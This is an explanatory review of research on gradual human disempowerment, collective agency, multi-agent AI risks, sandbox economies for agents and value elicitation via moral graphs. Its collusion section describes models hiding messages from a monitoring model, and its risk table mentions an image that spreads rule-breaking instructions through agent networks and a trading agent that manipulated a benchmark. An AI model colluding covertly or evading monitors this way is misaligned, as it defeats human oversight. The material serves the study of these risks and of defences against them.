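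The best objection to this evidence is that it may mistake coincidence for cause. Oil-rich states differ from others in many ways, including their colonial history and their neighbours. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and did not find that growing dependence on resources made them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one. Pensioners also fit the theory poorly, since most of them don't work but parties still compete for their votes.

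These examples make it doubtful that losing one form of dependence is enough to destroy an established democracy, but they don't show what would happen if several disappeared together. Norway still taxes wages and needs Norwegians to staff its police and army, and pensioners live among working relatives who expect to grow old. The danger is therefore plausible, though history gives no sound basis for estimating how likely it is.

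### Measuring the loss of influence

Kulveit and colleagues want to track how much economic activity and decision-making passes to AI, and to watch for similar shifts in politics and culture. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing income from AI to support people's participation, and developing AI delegates that represent individuals' interests. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists their research priorities as distinguishing helpful uses of AI from those that displace human influence, finding the tipping points, and testing which remedies work. It adds that the concept still needs a formal framework that defines it clearly, even for military AI alone.

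The most developed attempt to measure disempowerment comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory to describe who has the power to decide. A "decisive coalition" is a group that gets its way if all its members agree, and it is minimal if losing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux measure how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

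A committee of five people that decides by majority shows how this works. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, which makes ten in all. Suppose AI systems replace the members one at a time:

| AI members | Minimal coalitions made up only of people | Minimal coalitions made up only of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |

The number and size of the coalitions never change, so the loss is visible only in who belongs to them. After the second replacement, the three remaining people can still decide anything if they all agree, but after the third, people can't decide anything without help from an AI member.

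AI can also reduce human influence without joining the committee, by controlling which options reach it, much as the order of the rounds determined the outcome of the vote on extreme fasting. Moon and Boudreaux treat this "agenda control" as a separate path from removing people or giving AI a vote. They define the end point of the process as a single minimal coalition that decides everything. A human dictator would also fit that definition, so a low score for shared power doesn't by itself show that AI is responsible.

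Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as the military and critical infrastructure, and regular tests of whether an organisation could return decisions to people. Such tests can miss the possibility, raised in a comment on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, that human overseers recognise a failure and still do nothing, for instance because they fear legal liability.

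Other researchers have started with individuals. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models someone who takes advice from an AI and defines the person's disempowerment at time t as:

Dis(t) = V(alone) − E[V(t)]

V(alone) is how well the person could have done at the start without the adviser, and E[V(t)] is how well they can expect to do after dealing with it. Both measure success by the person's original goals. A positive result means that the person can expect to do worse than they could have done without the adviser. In the model, this can happen because the person becomes less able to achieve those goals through their own choices as the adviser gains influence. The model doesn't include the possibility that the advice changes the goals themselves.

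*Who's in Charge?* looked for signs of such effects in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand showed severe potential for disempowerment, such as a risk that the user would come to hold distorted beliefs. This is reassuring about a typical conversation, but even a low rate can affect many people when usage is this large. The study did not directly measure whether institutions are becoming less responsive.

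In May 2025, Raymond Douglas, one of Kulveit's co-authors, published *gradual disempowerment concrete research projects*, a list of follow-up projects. Douglas thought a capable undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours. One suggestion in the debate is to build AI that complements people instead of replacing them. A commenter on Douglas's list doubted that this would do more than delay full automation. The delay could still be valuable if people used it to change institutions, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to automate.

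### Agents made of other agents

Critch avoids treating harmful processes as agents, because that would confuse more than it explained. Kulveit, by contrast, treats groups as agents when they behave as if they had goals. Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak form the core of the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague. *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* describes "alignment interfaces", the points at which people, AI systems and institutions have to fit together, and argues against treating each one separately.

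The group's most ambitious project is a theory of what Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, calls superagents and subagents. A company is a superagent, and its departments and employees are subagents. Calling the company an agent is justified if attributing goals and beliefs to it helps predict what it will do. A superagent need not be more powerful than its members. Kulveit gives the example of a university's tea appreciation society, which has some goals of its own but little power over anyone.

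A good theory would describe a company and an employee with the same kind of mathematical object, so it could apply at any scale. It would represent goals and beliefs, including goals that one level has for another, as when a company wants more loyal staff. It would also cover conflicts in which a superagent (such as the company) gains power at the expense of its subagents (such as the employees). Kulveit hopes such a theory could eventually express what it means for a superagent to be kind to its subagents, and compares the ambition to the invention of game theory. In late 2024, Kulveit knew of no theory that met these requirements. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* groups the project with several related agendas, which together have an estimated five to ten full-time researchers.

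*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) formalises part of the problem by proposing a test of when a group acts as one agent. The test compares a detailed model of the members with a simpler model that treats the group as a single decision-maker. If the simpler model correctly predicts how the group responds to changes, the group counts as a collective agent.

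They tried this on five simulated countries with 1,000 citizens in total, each country voting on how much to pollute. Citizens benefited from their own country's pollution up to a point and were harmed by total world pollution. The researchers changed citizens' preferences, as a tax or an advocacy campaign might, and trained a neural network to translate those changes into new preferences for each country. They then compared the resulting predictions with a baseline that assumed no change in pollution.

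| How each country decides | Error when treated as one agent | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, which charges people for the costs their votes impose on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median citizen's choice | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| The choice of one citizen picked at random | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The first two rules made a country behave much like a single agent. Under the third, the simple model did worse than assuming nothing had changed. A voting rule can therefore help determine whether a group has anything like a stable goal. The test doesn't show whether that goal is good for the members. Jørgensen and colleagues also still lack a general theory of when collective agency will emerge.

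Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) study conflict between levels in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent an agent as a set of probabilities, with higher probabilities for outcomes it favours. To combine agents, they raise each agent's probabilities to a power that reflects its weight, multiply the results for each outcome, and rescale them to add up to one. An agent's welfare is the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the outcomes that occur. It benefits from joining a group if this average is higher when outcomes follow the group's probabilities than when they follow its own.

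Two hypothetical firms are planning a joint product and have equal weight in the decision. Both favour design A. Firm 1 ranks B second and almost rules out C, while Firm 2 ranks C second and almost rules out B. Firm 1 contains an engineering department and a sales department with equal weight, whose combined preferences are exactly the firm's.

| Agent | A | B | C | Welfare alone | Welfare in the joint venture |
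|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 60% | 39.99% | 0.01% | −0.67 | −0.60 |
| Firm 2 | 60% | 0.01% | 39.99% | −0.67 | −0.60 |
| Firm 1's engineers | 27% | 73% | 0.01% | −0.59 | −1.37 |
| Firm 1's sales staff | 86% | 14% | 0.01% | −0.41 | −0.27 |

The joint venture chooses A 98% of the time. Both firms gain, because each avoids the design it can hardly accept and gets its favourite far more often. The engineers, who wanted B, lose badly. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that an agent can benefit from joining a group while one of its parts is worse off. They also prove that two agents with different preferences can't both gain in this way when there are only two outcomes, but groups can when there are three or more.

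This meets Kulveit's demand for the same kind of object at every level, and it captures one form of conflict between levels. But it describes a single moment and leaves out bargaining and attempts by one level to change another. It also treats what an agent predicts as what it wants. That assumption suits language models, which learn by predicting text, better than it suits firms, which may predict a recession without wanting one. Lee and colleagues caution that the parts in their theory need not match identifiable components inside a real model.

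Even if researchers agreed on a theory, they would still have to choose how to describe the system. *a phylogeny of agents* imagines a fully automated firm that someone could model as a market, a system that makes predictions, or a single agent that maximises some quantity. The firm may look aligned under one description and misaligned under another. The engineers in the joint venture need a description that includes their department.

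## Cooperative AI and the safety of interacting agents

Research on cooperative AI tries to help AI agents, and people through them, reach outcomes that are better for all of them. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) argued that this should be a field in its own right, drawing on economics, political science and biology as well as computer science.

Researchers in cooperative AI describe alignment as "vertical" coordination, between a person and a machine that works for that person. Cooperative AI is mainly about "horizontal" coordination, between several principals whose preferences all count. The field takes those preferences as given, so it mostly doesn't address how to correct an agent that has the wrong goal.

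Cooperation is possible unless the parties' interests conflict completely, which is rare. If two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and in the vast majority the players share some interests. AI researchers had nevertheless won fame mainly with games such as chess, Go and two-player poker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Dafoe and colleagues estimated that 10–15% of machine-learning papers' citations of multi-agent research were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers.

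### Four capacities for cooperation

Dafoe and colleagues group the field's problems under four capacities, which they illustrate with self-driving cars:

- Understanding: a car needs to predict what others will do, for instance that a pedestrian looking at a phone may not have seen it.
- Communication: a car needs to recognise a police officer's wave, and to warn the cars behind it about debris on the road.
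- Commitment: a driver waiting for a parking space may be blocking the road. The driver would gladly let other cars past if they could credibly promise not to take the space.
- Institutions: drivers benefit from shared rules, which may be informal norms or formal schemes such as a congestion charge.

Understanding, communication and commitment are mainly skills of individual agents, while institutions shape what a whole population does. All four also matter when humans cooperate. To prepare for a pandemic, for example, governments have to judge what others can contribute, report outbreaks honestly, keep promises to share supplies during a crisis, and set up institutions to coordinate the work. Dafoe and colleagues wanted research to start early because conventions are hard to change once many systems depend on them.

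### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides the field's account of what can go wrong. It sorts failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal choose incompatible ways of reaching it. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated encounters, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

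They define conflict as any case in which agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would be better for some of them and worse for none. This includes the ruin of a shared resource as well as wars and lawsuits. In a benchmark called GovSim, groups of language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

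Collusion is cooperation between agents that people want to compete. Many German petrol stations adopted self-adjusting pricing software from 2017. Economists found that it raised margins by 28% in markets with two stations, and by 9% across all markets with more than one. The evidence is indirect because they inferred collusion from the margins, but it comes from real customers rather than a simulation.

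The driving and fishing results come from old models, so they are weak evidence of how often current models fail. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, which arise from the agents' goals and may get worse as agents become more capable.

Behind the three failures they see seven risk factors, any of which can contribute to more than one kind of failure.

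| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | An agent knows something that others don't and gains by hiding or distorting it | A trading agent trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark |
| Network effects | Errors grow as they pass from agent to agent | GPT-3.5 rewrote 100 news articles eight times, and its accuracy on questions about them fell from 96% to under 60% |
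| Selection pressures | Training, users or competition favour agents with harmful habits | When successful strategies passed to later generations, cooperation among GPT-4 agents declined from about 70% |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents' reactions to one another feed on themselves | Two simple pricing bots on Amazon ended up asking $24 million for a biology textbook |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or make threats that nobody can withdraw | The Soviet Union built a system to launch nuclear weapons if its leaders were incapacitated |
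| Emergent agency | A group gains abilities or goals that no member has | Separate tools for planning research, predicting molecules' properties and making chemicals might together design a dangerous compound |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers exploit the links between agents | One doctored image can spread rule-breaking instructions through a network of up to a million agents |

The evidence is thinnest for emergent agency. Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in which a group of advanced AI agents had become a collective agent that posed an obvious risk. They also note that later studies of the 2010 flash crash, a popular example of destabilising dynamics, concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms made the crash worse but didn't cause it.

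### A formula for what delegation can lose

Hammond and colleagues warn that even capable, aligned agents with very similar goals can produce disastrous outcomes. The proof appears in an earlier paper, *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024). In a delegation game, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. Every outcome has a payoff for each principal and each agent, and a principal's payoff may differ from its agent's. Welfare is the average payoff.

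Four measures, each with a maximum of 1, describe how well the arrangement works:

- Individual alignment (IA) compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. Multiplying all of someone's payoffs by ten, or adding five to each, leaves their preferences unchanged, so the measure first puts both sets of payoffs on a standard scale. It equals 1 minus half the distance between them, which gives 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones.
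- Individual capability (IC) is the share of the available gain that an agent secures for itself, given what the others do.
- Collective alignment (CA) shows how close the agents' preferences are to the welfare of the group. It reaches 1 only if all the agents have the same preferences.
- Collective capability (CC) shows how far the agents get beyond the worst result of acting separately. At 1, perfectly capable agents reach the highest welfare the game allows them.

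The principals' loss is the gap between the highest welfare they could have had and the welfare they get. Sourbut and colleagues prove that it has an upper limit:

loss ≤ (4K/n) × Σ Mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r × [(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R

The sum adds up the misalignment of the n agents, each weighted by Mᵢ, the stakes for its principal. The constant K depends on the distance measure. The square brackets contain the agents' failure to cooperate, measured by their own welfare. The highest welfare they could achieve is w*. Welfare in the worst stable outcome, where no agent can gain by changing course alone, is w₀ for perfectly capable agents and w_ε for the actual ones.

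The number r converts the agents' payoffs to the principals' scale. It lies between the smallest and largest ratios of a principal's stakes to its agent's. The term R corrects for differences in this ratio between pairs. With a suitable r, R is zero if all the ratios are equal or if CA is 1.

Perfect scores for both kinds of capability ensure that the agents reach their own highest welfare. If every agent is also perfectly aligned with its principal, no principal could do better without another doing worse. The principals are guaranteed their highest welfare as well only if the ratio of stakes is the same for every pair.

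### Two obedient fishing agents

Two firms fish the same waters, and each has an agent that does exactly what its owner wants. If both agents hold back, the fish recover and each firm earns 3. If only one overfishes, its firm earns 4 and the other earns 0. If both overfish, each firm earns 1.

Each agent earns more for its owner by overfishing, whatever the other does. If the other holds back, overfishing earns 4 instead of 3. If the other overfishes, overfishing earns 1 instead of 0. Both therefore overfish, and the firms earn a total of 2 instead of the 6 they would have earned if both had held back.

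Both agents score 1 for individual alignment and individual capability, so neither is at fault by those measures, but their collective capability is 0. In the formula, the misalignment term is 0, r is 1 and R is 0, so each firm can lose at most w* − w₀ = 3 − 1 = 2. Each firm loses the full 2, entirely because cooperation fails.

An enforceable agreement would solve the problem. With a fine of 2 for overfishing, an agent whose rival holds back would earn 2 by overfishing and 3 by holding back. If the rival overfished, the agent would earn −1 by overfishing and 0 by holding back. Both agents would therefore hold back, neither would pay the fine, and together they would earn 6.

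Sourbut and colleagues count any means of working together, whether a contract, a norm or a conversation, as collective capability. They acknowledge an alternative view, in which an agreement changes the game itself. On that view, overfishing is the only sensible choice for agents in a true overfishing dilemma, and better cooperative skills would have kept them out of it.

Changing the agents' goals produces the opposite failure. Suppose each agent aims for the largest combined catch this season, scoring it 3 if both overfish, 2 if one does and 1 if neither does. The agents agree completely and cooperate perfectly, so both overfish. Their owners again earn a total of 2. Each agent's alignment with its owner is about 0.15 on the distance measure from Sourbut and colleagues' experiments.

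Unequal scales cause a subtler problem. Suppose both agents rank the outcomes as their owners do, but the first agent's payoffs are on a scale five times as large. The agreement with the highest total for the agents lets only the first firm overfish and leaves the second with nothing, because 5 × 4 + 0 = 20 is more than 5 × 3 + 3 = 18.

| Each agent's goal | How the agents deal with each other | Payoffs to the two owners | Total |
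|---|---|---|---|
| Its owner's profit | Separately | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Its owner's profit | By enforceable agreement | 3 and 3 | 6 |
| The largest combined catch this season | In full cooperation | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Its owner's profit, with the first firm's counted five times | In full cooperation | 4 and 0 | 4 |
| The two firms' combined profit | Separately | 3 and 3 | 6 |

The bottom row shows why the formula gives a guarantee rather than a forecast. An agent that pursues the firms' combined profit scores only about 0.47 for alignment with its own owner, but two such agents hold back without any agreement and earn each owner three times as much as perfectly obedient agents acting separately. People can therefore get a good outcome without success on all four measures. Sourbut and colleagues describe that success as necessary for good outcomes, but it is necessary only to guarantee them.

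The guarantee is also weak unless alignment is already high. In the fishing game, if the agents' alignment scores are below about 0.84, the misalignment term alone exceeds the largest loss the firms could suffer. Sourbut and colleagues also generated small random games and varied one of the four measures at a time. The principals' welfare rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. This gives some support to aligning single models first, though the result may not hold for large populations of agents.

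The measures would be difficult to apply outside a simulation. Sourbut and colleagues could estimate alignment from limited observations much more easily than capability, because an observer rarely sees what agents would have achieved by behaving differently. The model also leaves out anyone without an agent.

### Safeguards in the market between agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, considers a large network of AI agents that trade with one another. It suggests that such a network could be the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do. The paper calls this a "patchwork AGI" because no single agent in it would be general.

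They illustrate the idea with a financial report. One agent coordinates the work, a second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to analyse trends. Together they can produce a report that none of them could write alone. A patchwork AGI would combine agents in this way across nearly every kind of work, with agents finding and hiring one another as needed. People might also do narrow jobs for it, such as physical tasks, while the agents set the objectives.

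One reason to expect this is that single agents have uneven skills. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, found that capabilities had improved rapidly but were still uneven in August 2026. This reason would no longer apply if single models became general first. A second reason, cost, would still apply, because businesses won't pay for the most powerful model when a cheaper specialist is good enough. Shared standards that let agents from different companies communicate make such specialists easier to combine.

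A patchwork AGI could be hard to recognise. A company can test a single powerful model before release, but a network that grows by itself has no developer or release. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems no member could solve alone, and for stable clusters that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

They propose four layers of defence: market design, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. The most distinctive is the market design, in which agents would trade inside a "sandbox economy", a controlled space separated from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), published three months earlier, classifies sandboxes by how easily activity crosses their boundary and by whether someone designed them or they arose spontaneously. It predicts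 that riskier sectors will need sandboxes with tighter boundaries, at least for testing.

Tomašev and colleagues would give every agent in the sandbox a permanent identity tied to a legal owner, so that victims could trace harm to that owner. A tamper-proof log would record what agents do. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if, for example, transactions suddenly multiplied. Barriers between parts of the market would stop an agent that runs code from directly calling one that holds data.

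Other rules would use prices. If an agent fills a shared database with repetitive text, every other agent's searches become slower and less accurate. The market could charge a high fee for adding an entry that is 95% redundant and a low fee for adding new, verifiable information. The fee would make the agent's owner pay for harm to others, as a pollution tax does.

Agents would also post a bond before taking on high-stakes tasks and lose it if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. The bond deters cheating only if the overseer catches it often enough. Suppose an agent has posted $10,000 and could gain $2,000 by cheating. Its expected penalty is $5,000 if the overseer catches half of all cheats, but only $1,000 if it catches one in ten, which is too little to offset the gain.

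None of this replaces single-model alignment. Tomašev and colleagues require every agent in the market to be individually aligned, open to inspection, and possible to shut down. But they think the market may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because transactions between agents are easier to observe than the reasoning inside one model.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. An agent economy is useful only if it can affect the outside world, but every channel that lets it do so can also let harm escape. People may have to approve important actions, but agents could overwhelm them with requests or manipulate them. Safety checks take time and computing power, so careless agents may undercut careful ones. To counter this, they propose a safety certificate that customers would pay extra for, though they concede that estimating risks in advance is often hard.

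Another difficulty is that the layers protect one another only if they tend to fail for different reasons. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to power many agents. If the traders, overseers and monitors all ran on the same model, one flaw could cause several layers to fail at once.

Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by who can impose rules: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations agree on common rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The sandbox fits the first two. On the open internet, some failures are beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls, and a company could send its agents there to avoid the sandbox's fees. Despite these limits, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's joint 2026 call for research proposals, names the sandbox as an inspiration.

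### Does cooperative skill help agents collude?

An obvious objection to cooperative AI, which Dafoe and colleagues raise themselves, is that the skills it develops would also help agents work together against people. Understanding others reveals their weaknesses, and an agent that can make a believable promise can also make a believable threat. Even the fishing agreement, which benefits the firms by limiting their catch, may look like a cartel to their customers if it raises the price of fish.

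The most worrying case is collusion between an AI system and another that is supposed to check its work, because many proposals for controlling advanced AI depend on such checks. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, researchers told one model to hide a message for another in innocent-looking text while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while the older GPT-2 showed no ability to do it. The experiment shows that models can collude in secret when instructed to, and although it doesn't show that they would choose to, the higher success rates of the newer models are still a reason for concern.

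Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large increases in cooperative skill, if widely shared, tend to do more good than harm. They give three reasons. First, cooperation benefits those who take part, while harm to outsiders is a side effect that will often be smaller. Second, improvements in cooperation add up, whereas improvements in coercion tend to cancel out when everyone makes them, much as two chess players who train equally hard remain evenly matched. Third, over the long run of biological and human history, larger cooperative groups seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones.

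The hypothesis depends heavily on the skill being widely shared. Gains in coercion cancel out only between parties that gain equally, and people without capable agents may not keep up. The landlords' tenants would get only the side effect of better cooperation between the pricing agents. The historical argument is weaker still. Dafoe and colleagues note that competition between groups plausibly drove many of those advances, and the groups that lost did not share in the benefits. They present the hypothesis as a starting point for research, which seems appropriate.

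As a narrower reply, Dafoe and colleagues suggest that researchers favour developing skills that help honest cooperation more than coercion. An agent can ignore ordinary messages it finds unhelpful, so a channel for them gives others little power over it. Contracts that bind all parties may be safer than devices that let one party commit itself alone, since that party could use its commitment as a threat. Trusted mediators and hardware that verifies observations make honesty easier without making lies more convincing. However, these measures protect the agents only from one another, so four landlords could still use a binding contract to fix rents.

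Outsiders need a different kind of protection, one that makes it harder for agents to collude or easier to detect when they do. Some researchers believe that developers can prevent collusion fairly simply by giving agents different training data and goals and restricting how they communicate. Hammond and colleagues found very few tests of whether safety schemes withstand collusion. Developers could also reword every message between agents, which keeps the meaning but may destroy a hidden code. But watermarks, a similar kind of hidden signal in text, have proved surprisingly resistant to rewording.

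## Changing AI and human institutions together

Full-stack alignment starts a step earlier than cooperative AI, with how AI systems and institutions learn what people want. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) define it as aligning both AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value, at the same time. Several of them work at the Meaning Alignment Institute, a small non-profit that coordinates the research.

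The Full Stack Alignment Task Force, the wider group behind the idea, wants to change AI and human institutions together because misalignment in one layer of society puts pressure on the others. In the example of the landlords' town, the landlords would replace a fair pricing agent, and a housing charity that used profit-maximising software to rent out flats might end up charging as much as they do.

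### From a wish for connection to quarterly revenue

The "stack" consists of people, the AI systems they use, the companies that own those systems, and the surrounding markets and public bodies. Edelman and colleagues illustrate it with a social media platform. A user joins hoping for meaningful connection with others. The recommender system, which chooses what the user sees, records only engagement, such as clicks and time spent. The company turns this into daily active users, the number of people who open the app each day, and investors look at quarterly revenue. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* adds that oversight bodies see even less of what the user wanted, because they receive only takedown requests and compliance reports.

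Suppose a platform with a million users compares two feeds. People spend 60 minutes a day on feed A and 40 on feed B, but feed B leads twice as many users to meet their friends. If each minute earns one cent from advertisers, feed A brings in $600,000 a day and feed B $400,000. Both have the same number of daily active users, so a company that compares them on users and revenue could choose feed A even if nobody there wants users to be lonely.

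Edelman and colleagues give three reasons such distortion persists. First, incentives at one level distort values at another, as they do in the choice of feed. Second, shared goals become hard to discover or express. When politicians concentrate on test scores, parents and voters argue about how to raise them and stop discussing the goal of educating creative, well-rounded citizens. Third, elections and regulation take years to correct a problem, while technology changes much faster.

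They also blame engagement-driven feeds for political polarisation, though the experiment with chronological feeds gives that claim little support. The argument about the stack requires only that what the company measures differs from what users hope for.

### What preferences and plain text leave out

Most designers of AI and institutions represent what people want as preferences, which rank options without recording the reasons for the ranking. Someone who puts a career before relationships produces the same ranking whether they do so out of ambition or under pressure from others, and a recommender that learns from clicks treats compulsive scrolling as something the user wants. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with values, found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences instead.

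Economists have proposed fixes, such as ignoring choices that people make while addicted or misinformed. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone still has to decide which choices to ignore, and that the ranking can't help with that decision.

The main alternative is to write values down in ordinary language, as AI companies do in their constitutions and specifications, but such text can be ambiguous. If a developer tells a model to "be helpful to users" and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction supports providing them, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without giving the answers. Free text also allows political slogans and statements such as "The AI should be fun", which came from the public consultation for Anthropic's experimental constitution.

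This criticism is stronger against a short list of principles than against a document like OpenAI's current Model Spec, whose chain of command and worked examples settle some conflicts. Edelman and colleagues similarly exempt the law because it has precedents and procedures for interpretation. Joe Edelman makes a milder claim in a 2025 podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*. He doesn't object to text as long as its writers have a theory of what a value is, so that they know how much they need to say.

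### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues call their alternative "thick models of value". Philosophers call a concept such as "cruel" thick because calling an act cruel both describes and evaluates it, whereas calling it "bad" only evaluates it. A thick model likewise specifies what kind of thing a value is and how it relates to other values, but leaves people to decide which values to hold. Edelman and colleagues compare it to a grammar, which limits how people can build sentences but doesn't determine what they say.

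Such a model has to meet three requirements:

- It resists distortion. It separates values and norms from tastes, fads and addictions, and a considered change of mind from manipulation.
- It represents what people value together, such as trust within a community, as well as what benefits each of them individually.
- It carries over to new situations, because it keeps the reasons behind a value.

In the interview, Edelman offers a rough way to tell tastes, norms and values apart. A person with a taste for chocolate doesn't mind if others prefer vanilla. A norm, such as driving on the right, works only if everybody follows it. A value is something a person might want a wiser version of. A new manager, for instance, may be glad to learn from a mentor what to look for when hiring.

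The paper describes four ways of giving values and norms this kind of structure, and a single model can use several of them:

- Limit what counts. A criterion that is part of living well counts as a value, while "acquiring wealth" doesn't, because wealth is a means to something else.
- Tie it to practice. A rule counts as a norm only if a community accepts it or uses it to cooperate, which excludes mere trends.
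- Test its fitness. Honesty passes because it is useful to many different people in many situations. A norm passes if people could justify it to one another.
- Require an improvement. When honesty conflicts with tact, respect for the listener might explain when each should come first, and so improve on both.

Zhi-Xuan's work shows how an AI system could learn norms from people's behavior. The system watches people, infers what each of them is trying to achieve, and looks for moments when they set that goal aside. If drivers in a hurry regularly stop at red lights, their own goals don't explain why they stop, so the system infers a norm.

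### Building a moral graph

The most developed test of a thick model is Moral Graph Elicitation, which OpenAI funded through its Democratic Inputs programme. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried it with 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three requests to a chatbot: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent wants a ten-year-old to do his homework, or a user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.

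The process took a typical participant 15 minutes and had four steps:

1. Interview. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asked what an AI should consider when it answers the request. If the participant replied with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked what good the rule protects, when the participant had lived by it, or what an admired person would pay attention to.
2. Value card. The chatbot turned the replies into a short list of things the participant pays attention to in such a choice, with a title and a summary. It left out purely practical criteria. For someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend, a quiet room that suits close conversation reflects a value, but being open that evening doesn't. Participants could edit their cards.
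3. Judgement of wisdom. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three and judged whether the person in the story had become wiser. "Wiser" meant that the new value clarified what really mattered in the old one, or balanced it with something else important, so that the person no longer needed the old one.
4. Graph. Where a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the wiser one and labelled it with a context, such as advising someone in distress.

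About 97% of participants arrived at a card, including some who began with "Abortion is murder". Some who first wanted the chatbot to cite the Bible against abortion ended up with criteria such as whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience.

Klingefjord and colleagues didn't simply count arrows to find the wisest values. They used PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages, in which an arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that itself ranks highly:

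score(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ score(u)/L(u)

N is the number of values, and the sum covers every value u with an arrow to v. L(u) is the number of arrows leaving u, and d is usually 0.85. Suppose that majorities judge value A wiser than B, C and D, but judge E wiser than A. Counting incoming arrows puts A first, with three to E's one. If the score of a value with no outgoing arrows is split equally among all five values, PageRank puts E first with about 38% of the total score, followed by A with 34% and the others with 9% each.

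This can bring out knowledge that most participants lack. Among people who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more participants took part, it rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. However, a single arrow can decide the winner, as the one from A to E does here. The real graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, enough to connect fewer than 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs. GPT-4 determined which values were similar enough to compare, so it strongly influenced the order.

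About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well. The same share thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, after seeing it beside one that others judged wiser and one that others judged less wise. Klingefjord and colleagues also reran Anthropic's method of public consultation with similar samples, and their process scored higher on every relevant survey question. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, Republicans and Democrats who had chosen different values often agreed that a third was wiser than either. The graph contained only one small cycle like the one in the vote on extreme fasting. Klingefjord and colleagues expect more cycles on questions where one side can win only if the other loses, and for those they would fall back on voting or separate models.

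These results are good evidence that people accept the process, but weaker evidence that they would have reached the same judgements without GPT-4's help. The researchers designed the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and they concede they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) gives some reason to worry. Its experiment used a chatbot instructed to make 53 people's moral judgements stricter or more lenient. The interviewer in Moral Graph Elicitation had no such instructions. Still, testing stories that argue equally well for the opposite change would show how much the writing influences people's judgements.

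The trial also did not include training a model. In 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues were preparing one on a larger graph and expected to learn soon whether users preferred it. No results, independent replication or deployment seem to have appeared since. Edelman and colleagues still relied on the original trial in 2025 and listed larger and more diverse populations as an open question.

### Five uses, from assistants to democracies

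Edelman and colleagues propose using thick models in five areas:

- Personal assistants that help people pursue their values. Asked about health, an assistant might find out that its user cares about vitality and joy in movement more than about living as long as possible.
- Agents that understand social norms. A moderator of this kind would recognise when members of a minority are reclaiming a slur, and wouldn't ban them for it.
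- Negotiating agents that look for agreements good for every side.
- Markets that reward companies for improving people's lives.
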